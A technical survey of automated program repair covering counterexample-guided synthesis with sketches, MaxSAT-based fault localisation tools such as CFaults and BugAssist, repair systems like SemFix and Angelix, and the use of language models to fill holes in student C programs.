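# Program repair with language models guided by sketches and counterexamples: from student programs to coding agents in large codebases

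## Background: counterexample-guided synthesis, sketches and minimal edits

Automated program repair uses software to find a change that makes a faulty program behave as its developers intended. Older tools search for this change with logical solvers. Newer ones use a large language model to write the corrected code, and increasingly the model works as a coding agent that reads, edits and runs code over many steps. The software that gives the agent its tools and limits is called a harness. Models fix many bugs this way, but they often change more code than the task requires, which is called over-editing. A reviewer then has to read and trust a rewrite even when changing two characters would have fixed the bug.

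One proposed remedy limits which parts of a program the model may change. In *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization*, Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2025) built a version for student programs in C. Their tool first finds the statements whose change could remove a failure, a step called fault localisation. It then removes those statements, a language model fills the gaps, and a test suite checks the result. If a test fails, the failing input goes back to the model for another attempt. Could the same method keep a coding agent's edits small and checkable in a much larger codebase? Its parts come from program synthesis, where they have been used with solvers for about twenty years, but some of the guarantees they offer are lost when a language model replaces the solver.

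### The synthesis problem

Program synthesis constructs a program from a specification, a statement of what the program must do. The specification may be a logical formula, a slow but obviously correct reference program, a test suite or a natural-language description. An oracle is the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate program, such as a test run, a verifier or a human reviewer. A counterexample is a concrete input or program state on which a candidate violates the specification.

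The space of all programs is far too large to search blindly, so *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006) has the programmer write most of the answer. In its language, SKETCH, the programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with missing parts called holes, and a synthesiser fills the holes. The idea came from StreamBit, a 2005 system for programs that process streams of bits. StreamBit required programmers to express sketches as rewrite rules, and only one of its developers could write non-trivial ones. In SKETCH, a sketch looks like ordinary code. For example, suppose a programmer wants to isolate the rightmost 0 in a word of bits and half remembers a trick with an addition, a negation and a bitwise "and". The programmer writes the sketch `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)` and gives a plain loop that walks along the bits as the specification. The synthesiser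 then fills the two holes with 0 and 1.

Write $P(x)$ for the output that the specification demands on input $x$, and $S(x,c)$ for the output of the sketch when $c$ fills its holes. The synthesis problem asks for a $c$ that makes the following true:

$$\exists c\;\forall x:\; S(x,c)=P(x)$$

The problem is hard because it combines both quantifiers. An ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can find a $c$ that works on a handful of fixed inputs, but finding one that works on every input belongs to a harder class of problems.

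### The loop

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) gives one quantifier to a generator and the other to a checker. The 2006 system already ran the loop under the label "counterexample-driven", and Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík (2008), in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, use the name CEGIS for a generalised form. It goes like this:

1. Pick a random input and put it in a set $I$.
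2. The generator looks for a filling that meets the specification on every input in $I$. If none exists, the loop stops and reports that the sketch has no solution.
3. The checker looks for any input on which the filled sketch violates the specification. If none exists, the filling is the answer.
4. Otherwise the checker's counterexample joins $I$, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Note that step 2 binds each new candidate to all the earlier counterexamples, not just the latest.

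The method assumes that, for most sketches, a few inputs covering the corner cases are enough to determine the solution. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) presents this as an empirical hypothesis. It often holds, because each input tests every candidate at once. *Program Synthesis*, a project overview, reports that one input rules out about 90% of incorrect candidates. For one round of the AES cipher, the 2006 system had to fill a lookup table of 32,768 bits, which took 655 iterations of the loop and about an hour. But the hypothesis fails for some sketches. If the hole is a table of sums for all pairs of four-bit numbers, each input determines only one entry, so the loop has to go through every possible input.

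The size of the hole also affects how long synthesis takes. The 2006 system took 1,594 seconds to complete a sketch for counting the 1-bits in a 16-bit word. It took 22 seconds once the programmer specified that the shift amount starts at one and is multiplied by some whole number on each iteration. This is a reason for repair tools to cut out as little code as possible.

### A worked example

Take a function that must return the larger of $x$ and 3, for whole numbers $x$, and this sketch with one hole, $h$:

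```
if (x < h) return 3;
else return x;
```

To keep the arithmetic short, $I$ starts empty and the generator proposes the smallest $h$, counting up from 0, that agrees with every counterexample so far.

The first proposal is $h=0$. The input $x=1$ is not below 0, so the program returns 1 where it should return 3, and the checker reports $x=1$. Fixing that input requires $h$ to be above 1, so the next proposal is $h=2$. Now $x=2$ is not below 2, so the program returns 2, and the checker reports $x=2$. The next proposal is $h=3$. The program now returns 3 for every input below 3 and returns every other input unchanged, so no counterexample exists. (The filling $h=4$ would also work, since it treats only $x=3$ differently and both branches return 3 there.) Two counterexamples were enough to find a filling that is correct on all of the infinitely many inputs, and one would have been enough if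 the checker had reported $x=2$ first.

If a test suite with two tests, $x=1$ and $x=5$, replaces the checker, the filling $h=0$ still fails on $x=1$. The filling $h=2$ passes both tests, so the loop stops with a program that is wrong at $x=2$. The loop worked as designed, but the tests cannot distinguish $h=2$ from $h=3$, $4$ or $5$, which also pass.

Repair researchers call $h=2$ a plausible patch because it passes the available checks. A valid patch does what the developers intended. A patch overfits if it passes the checks but behaves wrongly on inputs they do not cover, and this is the main worry when tests are the only specification. Unlike $x=1$, the test $x=5$ is a regression test, because the program already handled that input with $h=0$ and must continue to do so. Without this test, $h=100$ would pass.

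*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes the two checkers by the queries they can answer. A correctness query returns "yes" if the program is correct and a counterexample otherwise. A counterexample query returns a counterexample or "none found", and may return "none found" even when the program is wrong. A test suite can answer only the counterexample query. The paper models standard CEGIS with this weaker query because many working systems have no checker that can prove a program correct. Even SKETCH verifies programs only up to a size limit. It completed a fast multiplication algorithm for 12-bit numbers, but the programmer had to prove the algorithm correct for larger ones.

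### What the classical loop guarantees

When a solver generates the candidate programs, the counterexample-guided loop has three guarantees, each of which holds only under certain conditions: any accepted program is correct, the search ends, and the loop reports when a sketch has no correct completion.

The synthesized program is guaranteed to be correct only if the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a program only when no input violates the specification. The counterexamples must also be correct. In the example, a faulty test that requires the output 3 for $x=4$ would rule out both correct fillings, $h=3$ and $h=4$.

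The loop is guaranteed to terminate when the set of hole fillings is finite. Each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that produced it, and step 2 prevents that candidate from being proposed again, so the loop cannot run for more rounds than there are fillings. With infinitely many fillings, it can run forever. Solar-Lezama gives an example of a sketch whose hole is a single number, where bit $i$ of that number must equal $i$ mod 2 for every $i$. Some number satisfies any finite set of these requirements, but no number satisfies them all, so the generator can always find another candidate and the checker can always find a counterexample to it.

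In the infinite case, it also matters which counterexamples the checker can supply. Jha and Seshia prove that always supplying the smallest one does not enlarge the class of programs the loop can learn. Supplying only counterexamples smaller than some correct behaviour already seen shrinks that class, at least for a generator with unlimited memory. This second restriction resembles the common industrial practice of simulating a system for about as long as its known good runs and assuming that any bug will show up by then.

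Synthesis can also succeed only if the sketch contains a correct program. If the example's first branch were `return 4`, no choice of $h$ would make the program correct. The single input $x=1$ would prove this, because the only possible outputs there are 4 and 1, both wrong. This negative result is useful for repair because it means that the fault localiser selected the wrong statement.

None of these guarantees covers the size of the edit. SKETCH does not search for the best way to complete a sketch, so only the placement of the holes can keep the change small.

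### When a language model fills the holes

Orvalho and colleagues replaced the solver with a language model and the verifier with a test suite. If only the generator changes and the checker stays sound, an accepted answer is as trustworthy as before. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a model proposes loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and the solver Z3 either proves them or returns a counterexample. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses a similar loop for Python functions that guide a planner, but it checks them on a finite set of training tasks, so the guarantee covers only those tasks.

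Replacing the solver with a language model loses the guarantee in step 2, because a model can return a filling that contradicts the inputs in $I$. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked models to infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) from labelled examples and counterexamples. Some answers contradicted examples already in the prompt, and some were not valid expressions. They therefore tested each proposal against every past counterexample before passing it on, and sent failures back to the model. Without this check, success fell from 85.7% to 66.7% on patterns with two levels of nested repetition, and from 76.2% to 66.7% on patterns with three. Each figure comes from 21 runs, so the exact gaps are unreliable. A stronger model can greatly improve the success rate, but it does not restore the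 guarantee. On the hardest patterns, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-120B.

Egolf and Tripakis (2026) point out in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* that repeated sampling from a language model also tends to yield identical programs, or programs that differ in text but behave the same. Forbidding earlier wrong answers in the prompt does not guarantee that the model avoids them. Their method instead uses a symbolic search that records every program it has visited and prunes partial programs that a counterexample already refutes. The model only supplies probabilities for what to try next. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method solved 30 of 32 problems, while the model alone solved none and the best search without a model solved 22. The method needs a logical specification and writes one function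 at a time, and Egolf and Tripakis do not present it as a competitor to frontier models.

When a model has failed ten times to fill a hole, it is also unclear whether an eleventh attempt would work or whether the hole is in the wrong place. A solver would eventually settle this. Counterexamples still help a model, even without a solver's guarantees. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) held the model, prompt and verifier fixed and varied only the feedback after a wrong answer. The model repaired 12.1% of its errors with no feedback, 10.0% when told only that its answer was rejected, 59.4% when given the violated requirements and 97.1% when also given a counterexample. The answers were short structured records of what a machine must do, which are much easier to correct than programs.

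### Three meanings of a small edit

Researchers measure the size of a repair by the number of statements it blames, by its distance from the original in text or syntax tree, or by whether any part of it is superfluous. The measures can disagree even on four lines. This program returns the larger of $x$ and 2, where it should return the larger of $x$ and 3:

```
1  y = x;
2  if (y < 2)
3      y = 2;
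4  return y;
```

Here are three repairs, each correct on every input. The last column counts the nodes inserted, deleted or relabelled in the syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure.

| Edit | Statements changed | Characters changed | Tree nodes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 2 and 3: write 3 for 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Line 4: `return y < 3 ? 3 : y;` | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Line 1: `y = x - 1;` and line 4: `return y + 1;` | 2 | 8 | 4 |

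Rewriting line 4 changes the fewest statements. Changing the two digits is the shortest edit in text and in tree distance, and probably the one a reviewer would want. The edit that shifts $x$ down and back up is not the smallest by any of these measures, but undoing either half makes the program wrong. All three repairs are minimal in the sense that the oracle would reject the program if any part of the edit were removed, which is a weaker requirement than being the smallest known fix.

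The weaker property is more practical because a harness can test for it by undoing parts of an edit and rerunning the oracle, without knowing what other repairs exist. Undoing one part at a time can miss a superfluous pair, such as a line that adds 1 and another that subtracts it. The result is also only as reliable as the oracle. If the only test is $x=0$, the change to line 2 in the two-digit repair looks removable, but removing it leaves a program that is wrong at $x=2$.

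A diagnosis is a set of statements that, once switched off or left free, allows the failing tests to pass. Choosing the diagnosis with the fewest statements can exclude a shorter fix from the sketch. Localisers like the one Orvalho and colleagues used find diagnoses with MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying all mandatory clauses of a logical formula and as many optional ones as possible. With failing tests at $x=0$ and $x=2$, line 1 and line 4 are each a diagnosis on their own. Lines 2 and 3 together are another, but neither is enough alone. A tool that keeps only the smallest diagnosis would cut its hole in line 1 or line 4, so a model filling that hole could not produce the two-digit repair. *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Large Language Models and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization*, a talk abstract from IIIA-CSIC, describes the diagnoses of their localiser, CFaults, as "subset-minimal",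 meaning that no member is superfluous. Lines 2 and 3 qualify, so a tool that tries several diagnoses could still find the shorter fix.

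## Locating faulty statements with a solver, and the program sizes it can handle

When a program fails a test, it cannot start from the test's input, execute every statement as written, and produce the expected output. Together, these three requirements form a logical formula with no solution, and a solver can find which statements to drop to make it solvable. Jose and Majumdar (2010) used this idea in *Cause Clue Clauses* to build BugAssist, a fault localiser for C.

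Their example is a function that computes a position in an array of three elements. On the input 1, the run takes the else-branch of a condition on line 1, adds 2 on line 4, and then reads position 3, which is one past the end. The formula for this run is:

$$\underbrace{\mathit{index}_1=1}_{\text{test input}}\;\land\;\mathit{index}_2=\mathit{index}_1+2\;\land\; i=\mathit{index}_2\;\land\;\underbrace{i<3}_{\text{requirement}}$$

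The variable `index` appears twice because its value before the addition differs from its value after it. BugAssist makes the test input and the requirement mandatory so that the solver can't remove the contradiction by changing the input or ignoring the requirement. The clauses from program statements are optional, and BugAssist groups them so that the solver keeps or drops all the clauses of one statement together. A MaxSAT solver then keeps as many optional clauses as it can, and the statements it drops are the candidate fault.

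Here the solver drops the addition on line 4, which is a sensible place to look because replacing the 2 with −1, 0 or 1 keeps the position inside the array. To find an alternative, BugAssist makes line 4 mandatory and solves again, which yields the condition on line 1. It can also attempt simple repairs. It tries the constants next to 2, finds that 3 still fails, and suggests 1.

One failing test is rarely enough to find every fault in a program. Given several failing tests, BugAssist lists the diagnoses for each one separately and ranks them by how many tests they appear in. This ranking can favour a diagnosis that explains the failures without identifying the mistakes. A later tool, SNIPER, merges one diagnosis from each test's list, in every possible combination. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of failing tests.

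### One formula for all the failing tests

Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2024), in *CFAULTS*, put all the failing tests into a single formula instead. Their tool, CFaults, follows model-based diagnosis, a theory from the 1980s for finding the broken components of a system such as a circuit. In a program, the components are the statements. Each statement $c$ gets a true-or-false variable $h(c)$, which is true if the statement is healthy. If $F_c$ is the formula for what the statement does, the whole program is:

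$$P=\bigwedge_{c\in C}\big(\lnot h(c)\lor F_c\big)$$

A healthy statement must behave as written, and an unhealthy one places no restriction on the run. Let $o$ stand for one failing test, meaning its input together with its expected output. A set of statements $\Delta$ is a diagnosis for that test if this formula has a solution:

$$P\;\land\; o\;\land\bigwedge_{c\in C\setminus\Delta}h(c)\;\land\bigwedge_{c\in\Delta}\lnot h(c)$$

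For failing tests $o_1,\dots,o_m$, the program appears once per test, as $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the formula becomes:

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{m}\big(P_i\land o_i\big)\;\land\bigwedge_{c\in C\setminus\Delta}h(c)\;\land\bigwedge_{c\in\Delta}\lnot h(c)$$

Each copy has its own program variables, but all copies share the variables $h(c)$. A statement that is unhealthy in one test is therefore unhealthy in all of them, so a single $\Delta$ has to account for every failure.

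CFaults builds this formula from C source code in four steps:

1. It writes one copy of the program for each failing test into a single C file. Reading input becomes reading from an array that holds the test's input, printing becomes writing to a buffer, and every exit jumps to the next copy.
2. It attaches an on/off switch to each statement, which plays the role of $h(c)$, and uses the same switch in every copy. An ordinary statement runs only if its switch is on. When the switch of an `if` condition is off, a free variable decides which branch to take, and each test has its own free variable.
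3. It passes the file to CBMC, a bounded model checker. CBMC translates a C program into a formula that covers all runs up to a fixed number of loop iterations, and normally searches for a run that violates an assertion. CFaults ends the file with the assertion that at least one test fails. Any run that violates this assertion passes all the tests, so its switch settings are a diagnosis.
4. It makes CBMC's formula mandatory and adds one optional clause per switch, requiring the switch to be on. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest set of switches to turn off.

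Each optional clause has a weight, which is the penalty for dropping it. Freeing a condition can skip a whole block of code, so the condition of an `if` without an `else` weighs as much as all the statements inside the block combined. Statements that read input or print output weigh much more than the rest, because switching them off often makes a test pass without revealing anything about the program's logic.

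The 2024 version also has an optional refinement step. Deleting a statement is a crude test of whether it is wrong, since many bugs need a replacement. CFaults therefore takes the statements from the first diagnosis, lets the solver choose values for parts of them, and solves again with all other statements enabled. This can narrow a fault down to half of a condition. On the student programs, refinement led to a smaller diagnosis in about 16% of cases.

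### A program with three wrong conditions

The following program from the CFaults paper should print the largest of three numbers. The gaps in the line numbers are comments.

```
4   scanf("%d%d%d", &f, &s, &t);
5   if (f < s && f >= t)
7       printf("%d", f);
8   if (f > s && s <= t)
10      printf("%d", s);
11  if (f > t && s > t)
13      printf("%d", t);
```

All three conditions are wrong, and all three tests fail. The last column gives the conditions that must be free for each test to pass if every read and print stays switched on.

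| Input (f, s, t) | Expected | Printed | Conditions to free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | nothing | line 11 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | lines 5 and 11 |
| −1, 3, 1 | 3 | nothing | line 8 |

Only lines 5, 8 and 11 together explain every failure, which is the diagnosis CFaults aims for. Refining line 5 then shows that only its left half, `f < s`, is faulty.

BugAssist finds 8, 21 and 9 diagnoses for the three tests, 32 of them distinct. It picks lines 4 and 13 because that pair appears in all three lists. With the `scanf` on line 4 switched off, the solver can give the variables any values that lead to the right output. For the second test it could choose 6, 7 and 1, so that line 7 prints the 6, and switching off line 13 suppresses the extra 1. The tests pass, but a programmer who looks at lines 4 and 13 learns nothing about the three wrong conditions. SNIPER does find these conditions, on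 lines 5, 8 and 11, but combining the lists in all 8 × 21 × 9 = 1,512 ways leaves 1,297 different diagnoses to sort through.

### How often the solver finishes

In 2024, Orvalho and colleagues compared CFaults with BugAssist and SNIPER on two sets of C programs, with a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory per program. The first set held 41 versions of TCAS, a program of about 180 lines from Siemens, with deliberately inserted faults. The second held 486 faulty student programs from the first lab class of a programming course. CFaults found a diagnosis for all 41 TCAS versions and for 483 of the student programs. The original code of BugAssist and SNIPER was unavailable or no longer worked, so Orvalho and colleagues used new prototypes of both.

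A year later, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, ran a revised CFaults on the full collection of 1,431 student programs. Two static analysers, which look for common errors without running the code, flagged problems such as uninitialised variables in 749 programs, so CFaults did not send those to the solver. Of the remaining 682, CFaults diagnosed 480 (70%), ran out of time on 188 and ran out of memory on 14.

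| Tool | TCAS, 2024 (41 versions) | Student programs, 2024 (486) | Student programs, 2025 (682) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFaults | 41 | 483 | 480 |
| BugAssist | 41 | 454 | 265 |
| SNIPER | 7 | 446 | 234 |

CFaults still beats the older tools by a wide margin, but more than a quarter of these classroom exercises needed more than an hour of solving. The added lab classes cover loops, text and arrays, which probably explains much of the drop. The number of faults may matter too. In a survey of program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) note that tools usually assume the program is almost correct, which is often untrue of beginners' programs.

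These figures count the programs for which a tool returned a diagnosis consistent with all the failing tests. They do not measure how often the tool selected the line a person would change. There is some evidence that the locations are useful to people. Students in a first-year C course received CFaults' diagnoses as hints in 2024, and 69% of those surveyed found them helpful.

### What a diagnosis does not prove

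A repair tool can cut out the selected statements and use what remains as a sketch, but nothing guarantees that the sketch has a correct completion. Suppose a program reads a number `x` and should print 1 if it is above 5 and 0 otherwise:

```
1  big = 0;
2  x = 0;
3  if (x > 5)
4      big = 1;
5  printf("%d", big);
```

Line 2 is wrong. The program prints 0 for inputs 9 and 3, but 0 is correct only for 3, so the test with input 3 passes and the test with input 9 fails.

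CFaults encodes only the failing test, and a fault in any one of three statements could account for the failure. If line 2 is disabled, `x` keeps the value 9 and the program prints 1. If line 1 is disabled, `big` has no starting value, so the solver can set it to 1. If the condition on line 3 is left free, the run can enter the block. Each diagnosis contains one statement, and all three have the same weight under the scheme described above, so the solver cannot rank the real mistake above the other two.

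Two of the three locations allow a correct repair. A programmer can delete line 2, or change line 1 to `big = (x > 5);`, which stores the result before line 2 sets `x` to 0. No repair exists at line 3 because `x` is 0 by then for every input, so any condition on `x` takes the same branch for 3 and for 9. Writing `if (1)` there would make the failing test pass but break the one that used to pass.

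Adding the passing tests to the formula would not fully solve this. The free variable that stands for a condition can take a different value in each test even when the program is in the same state, which a real expression cannot do. A diagnosis therefore shows only that some values at those lines would make the failing tests pass, not that some code would produce those values.

Missing code is harder to locate because a diagnosis can only contain statements that exist. If the programmer forgot a line, the solver either selects a nearby statement whose removal happens to produce the right output or finds nothing. Refinement helps somewhat, since a freely chosen value can stand in for the missing computation. The solver also cannot locate faulty code that no failing test executes, as Orvalho and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper.

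### Loops and failing tests enlarge the formula

A loop may run any number of times, but a formula has a fixed length, so the user must set a limit on the number of iterations. CFaults writes out the loop that many times, with a separate switch for each statement in each iteration. If the limit is too low, the formula leaves out runs that the correct program would need, and a diagnosis may hold for the shortened program but not for the original. A higher limit makes the formula larger, and nested loops multiply this growth.

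Loops are also easy to encode incorrectly. In the 2024 version, switching off a loop's condition forced the loop to continue, so the solver could not end a loop whose condition was always true. The 2025 version corrects this by letting the solver choose whether the loop continues.

Each failing test adds another copy of the program. A TCAS version can have up to 131 failing tests, so about 180 lines of source grow to roughly 23,000 before CBMC starts. CFaults handled programs of this size, and its developers did not attribute any slowdown in the 2024 experiments to the number of tests. SNIPER, which combines lists of diagnoses, ran out of memory on 34 of the 41 versions.

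Hitting set dualisation (HSD) keeps a separate formula for each test. It proposes a diagnosis, which is a set of possibly faulty statements, and checks it against the tests one by one. If a test still fails, the solver returns a group of statements that cannot all be correct. The next diagnosis must include at least one statement from every group found so far. This is a counterexample-guided loop in which the counterexamples are groups of statements rather than failing inputs.

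Orvalho and colleagues adapted HSD to C in 2025. It diagnosed 375 of the 682 student programs, while CFaults, which uses a single formula, diagnosed 480. On 12,147 faulty Boolean circuits, HSD did better, with a success rate of 80% against 74% for CFaults. As the number of failing observations on the circuits rose from 10 to 50, CFaults' success rate fell from 82% to 69%, and HSD's from 87% to 76%. These declines are similar, so splitting up the formula does not remove most of the difficulty that extra tests add.

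### Reaching large programs by encoding less

Spectrum-based localisation avoids the solver. It runs the tests, records which statements each one executes, and gives a high score to statements that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. One widely used score, Tarantula, is:

$$\mathrm{susp}(s)=\frac{\mathrm{failed}(s)/\mathrm{total\ failed}}{\mathrm{passed}(s)/\mathrm{total\ passed}+\mathrm{failed}(s)/\mathrm{total\ failed}}$$

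*SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) works through an excerpt from TCAS with five tests, two of which fail. The faulty line, `bias = down_sep`, runs in both failing tests and in one of the three passing ones. Its score is $1/(1/3+1)=0.75$, the highest in the excerpt. The condition above it runs in all five tests and scores 0.5. The calculation takes little compute at any program size, but it only measures the correlation between running a statement and failing a test, so statements that always run together get the same score. The method also ranks statements individually, without checking whether changing them could fix anything.

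The repair tool SemFix uses the ranking to decide where to apply a solver. It takes the top statement, runs each test normally up to that point, and treats the statement's value as unknown. In the example, one failing test has `up_sep` at 11 and `down_sep` at 110, and it passes only if the value is above 110. The other failing test has `up_sep` at −20 and needs a value above 60. A passing test, with `up_sep` at 0, keeps passing only if the value is at most 100. SemFix tries constants first, then sums, and arrives at `up_sep + 100`, which gives 111, 80 and 100 in the three tests. If no expression works, it moves on to the next statement in the ranking.

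SemFix runs this search as a counterexample-guided loop that starts with only the failing tests. With suites of 50 tests, it repaired 48 of 90 faulty programs at four minutes per attempt. The programs ranged from 135 to 9,366 lines. It fixed only 5 of the 27 bugs in which code was missing. Of the 42 programs it failed to repair, 8 failed because of loop bounds and another 15 needed changes to more than one line.

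Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), in *DirectFix*, objected to choosing the location before looking for the repair. A suspiciousness score doesn't measure how simple the fix at that location would be, so a tool that commits to the top-ranked line may produce a convoluted patch. DirectFix encodes finding the location and finding the repair in one formula, which represents each expression as a small circuit of operators, variables and constants. The formula requires the program to pass the tests but makes keeping each existing connection in the circuits optional. A solver that keeps as many connections as possible therefore finds the fault and the smallest change to the program's expressions at the same time.

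The results support searching for small edits. On 44 programs that both tools repaired, DirectFix changed an average of 2.31 nodes of the syntax tree, and SemFix changed 6.36. Mechtaev and colleagues then ran much larger test suites on the repaired programs and found new errors in 31% of DirectFix's repairs and 54% of SemFix's. But DirectFix went back to encoding the whole program, and on TCAS it took an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds, against 9 seconds for SemFix. For programs larger than TCAS, the researchers had to name the suspicious functions by hand. DirectFix repaired 58 of the 98 programs, which ranged from 107 to 2,909 lines.

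The same team, Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, then dropped the whole-program formula in *Angelix*. Angelix uses spectrum-based scores to choose up to ten suspicious expressions and leaves only their values open. For each test, it looks for runs that pass and records the values the expressions took, along with the values of nearby variables at the time. The solver then has to find expressions that produce the recorded values. The size of this record does not depend on the size of the program, and the record still captures how a change in one place affects another.

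A bug in GNU Coreutils, a collection of command-line tools, shows why some repairs must change several places together. The fix must skip an assignment and add a condition before a memory allocation. Adding the condition alone fails because the assignment overwrites the variable that the condition checks. Angelix treats both conditions and the assigned value as unknowns. It finds that one test passes if both conditions are false and another passes only if the second is true, then constructs conditions that fit. If no combination of values makes a test pass, Angelix moves on to other expressions without trying to write code.

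| Tool | What the solver has to represent | Program size in lines | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemFix | One statement's value | 135–9,366 | 48 of 90 |
| DirectFix | The whole program, or functions chosen by hand | 107–2,909 | 58 of 98 |
| Angelix | Up to ten expressions | 77,000–2,814,000 | 28 of 82 |

The three tools were tested on different bugs, so their repair counts do not show which is best. Angelix cannot add new statements or variables, so only 32 of its 82 bugs had a known fix of a kind it could write. It repaired 28 of those, taking about half an hour each on average. It missed three of the other four because the scores ranked the faulty expression too low.

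Mechtaev and colleagues helped Angelix with localisation by giving it the names of the source files that the developers had changed, as earlier studies had done. Finding the right file is a large part of the work in a program of nearly three million lines. Many of the 28 patches were only plausible. Ten were equivalent to the developers' fixes, and six deleted functionality. Angelix produced four patches for Wireshark, the largest program, and none was equivalent to the developers' fix.

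### Other languages and larger code since 2025

Recent work has extended formula-based localisation more to new kinds of input than to larger programs. Orvalho and colleagues describe PyVeritas, which uses a language model to translate Python into C and then runs CFaults on the result. With some models, it reached accuracies of up to 80–90% on two sets of Python programs. The solver diagnoses the C program, so the diagnosis can be wrong for the Python program if the model removed the original bug or added another during translation.

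A separate tool by Graussam builds the switches into CBMC's encoding rather than into the C source, and its fault model covers pointers and arrays. It needs a person to annotate each function for analysis and so far supports only integers and floating-point numbers, which ruled it out for the student programs.

Memory errors, which are common in large C programs, also limit CFaults. If CBMC detects an invalid memory access, CFaults reports it and stops, because the solver might otherwise base a diagnosis on states that no real C program can reach. Orvalho and colleagues expect that large codebases, concurrent programs and libraries with complex contracts would need further engineering, and that results there could differ. Coding agents already work on large codebases, but they locate faults by searching and reading files, without a solver to confirm that changing the chosen lines could make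 the failing tests pass.

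## Repairing student C programs with a solver-made sketch and a language model

Student exercises are a good place to try repair with sketches because the programs are short and the lecturer already has a correct solution to compare them with. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a tool for Python courses that relies on both facts and is known in later papers as AutoGrader.

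AutoGrader needs the lecturer's solution and a set of correction rules for common mistakes. One exercise asks for the derivative of a polynomial, which the program receives as a list of coefficients. For $2-3x+x^2+4x^3$ the list is [2, −3, 1, 4], and the right answer is [−3, 2, 12]. A student posted this attempt on a course forum (with different names):

```
1   def derivative(coeffs):
2       result = []
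3       skipped = 0
4       if len(coeffs) == 1:
5           return result
6       for i in range(0, len(coeffs)):
7           if coeffs[i] == 0:
8               skipped += 1
9           else:
10              result.append(coeffs[i] * i)
11      return result
```

The loop starts at position 0, so the answer begins with an extra 0. Line 7 skips zero coefficients, which moves later terms out of place. For a constant, line 5 returns an empty list where the exercise requires [0].

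Suppose the lecturer has written three rules: a `return` may return [0], a `range` may start one later, and an equality test may become `False`. These rules apply in five places in the program (lines 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11), which gives $2^5=32$ candidate programs. AutoGrader turns each choice into a hole for SKETCH to fill. Whenever SKETCH finds a correct filling, AutoGrader requires the next one to use fewer corrections. AutoGrader stops when no such filling exists, so the last correct filling uses the fewest corrections the rules allow. Here it changes lines 5, 6 and 7.

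AutoGrader also checks its answers more thoroughly than most graders do. For this exercise, it compares each candidate with the lecturer's solution on more than 65,000 inputs (all lists of up to four 4-bit numbers), whereas the course's own grader ran ten tests.

On thousands of student attempts, most from MIT's introductory courses, AutoGrader corrected 65% of the incorrect ones in about ten seconds each. Many of those it didn't correct contained mistakes that no local rule covers. For example, in an exercise on evaluating polynomials, 260 of 541 wrong attempts looked up a coefficient's position with Python's `index` function, which returns the first match and so gives the wrong position when two coefficients are equal.

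### Borrowing from correct programs

*Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2018) replaced the hand-written rules with other students' correct programs. Its tool, Clara, groups two correct programs together if they have the same loop structure and their variables take the same values in the same order on the test inputs. To repair a wrong program, Clara searches each group for expressions that could replace the wrong ones and renames their variables to fit the program. A solver then picks the consistent set of replacements that changes the program least.

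Clara repaired 97% of 4,293 incorrect attempts from an online MIT course. A version of AutoGrader with fewer rules, which its developers had tuned for speed, repaired 19%. The 97% somewhat overstates Clara's ability, because Clara can always replace the whole attempt with a correct program that has the same loops, and 436 of the attempts were empty. Gulwani and colleagues therefore read 100 of the repairs and judged 72 to be the smallest and most natural fix. Another nine were nearly as small but contained an unnecessary change.

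Ahmed, Fan and colleagues designed *Verifix* to produce repairs that a tool can prove correct. It aligns the student's program with a single reference solution by control flow, the order in which branches and loops can execute. This works for simple exercises, where most people write much the same program. *Peer-aided Repairer* (2024) reports that, across four labs of increasing difficulty, Verifix's success rate was 92.1% on the easiest and 21.5% on the hardest.

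Clara is more flexible, since it requires only the loops to match and can add a missing `if`, but it still needs a correct program with those loops. *Flexible Control Flow Graph Alignment for Delivering Data-Driven Feedback* (2024) cites an earlier finding that Clara failed on 35.5% of incorrect programs from several introductory exercises. On the C programs that Orvalho and colleagues used, Clara repaired 34.6% within 90 seconds and Verifix about 6%.

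A shortage of correct programs probably explains part of Clara's drop from 97%. Gulwani and colleagues had 12,973 correct programs for three exercises. The C programs come from *C-Pack of IPAs* (Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho, 2022), a collection from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon whose first version had 653 correct programs for 25 exercises.

### Asking a language model to fill the holes

A language model can write a missing line without first finding a correct program of the same shape. Orvalho and colleagues therefore kept using a solver to locate the fault but had a model write the repair. Their experiments use a later version of the C collection, which covers three academic years and contains 1,431 incorrect programs, all of which compile but fail at least one test. The exercises cover basic input and output, loops, characters, arrays and strings.

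For each program, the system works as follows:

1. CFaults, the MaxSAT localiser from the previous section, selects the faulty lines.
2. The system replaces each selected line with a numbered hole. It puts the resulting sketch in a prompt together with the exercise description and the tests, and asks the model to complete all the holes.
3. The model returns a complete C program.
4. The system compiles this program and runs the tests. If all of them pass, it accepts the program.
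5. If a test fails, the system tells the model that its answer was wrong, gives the input and expected output of one failing test, and goes back to step 3.

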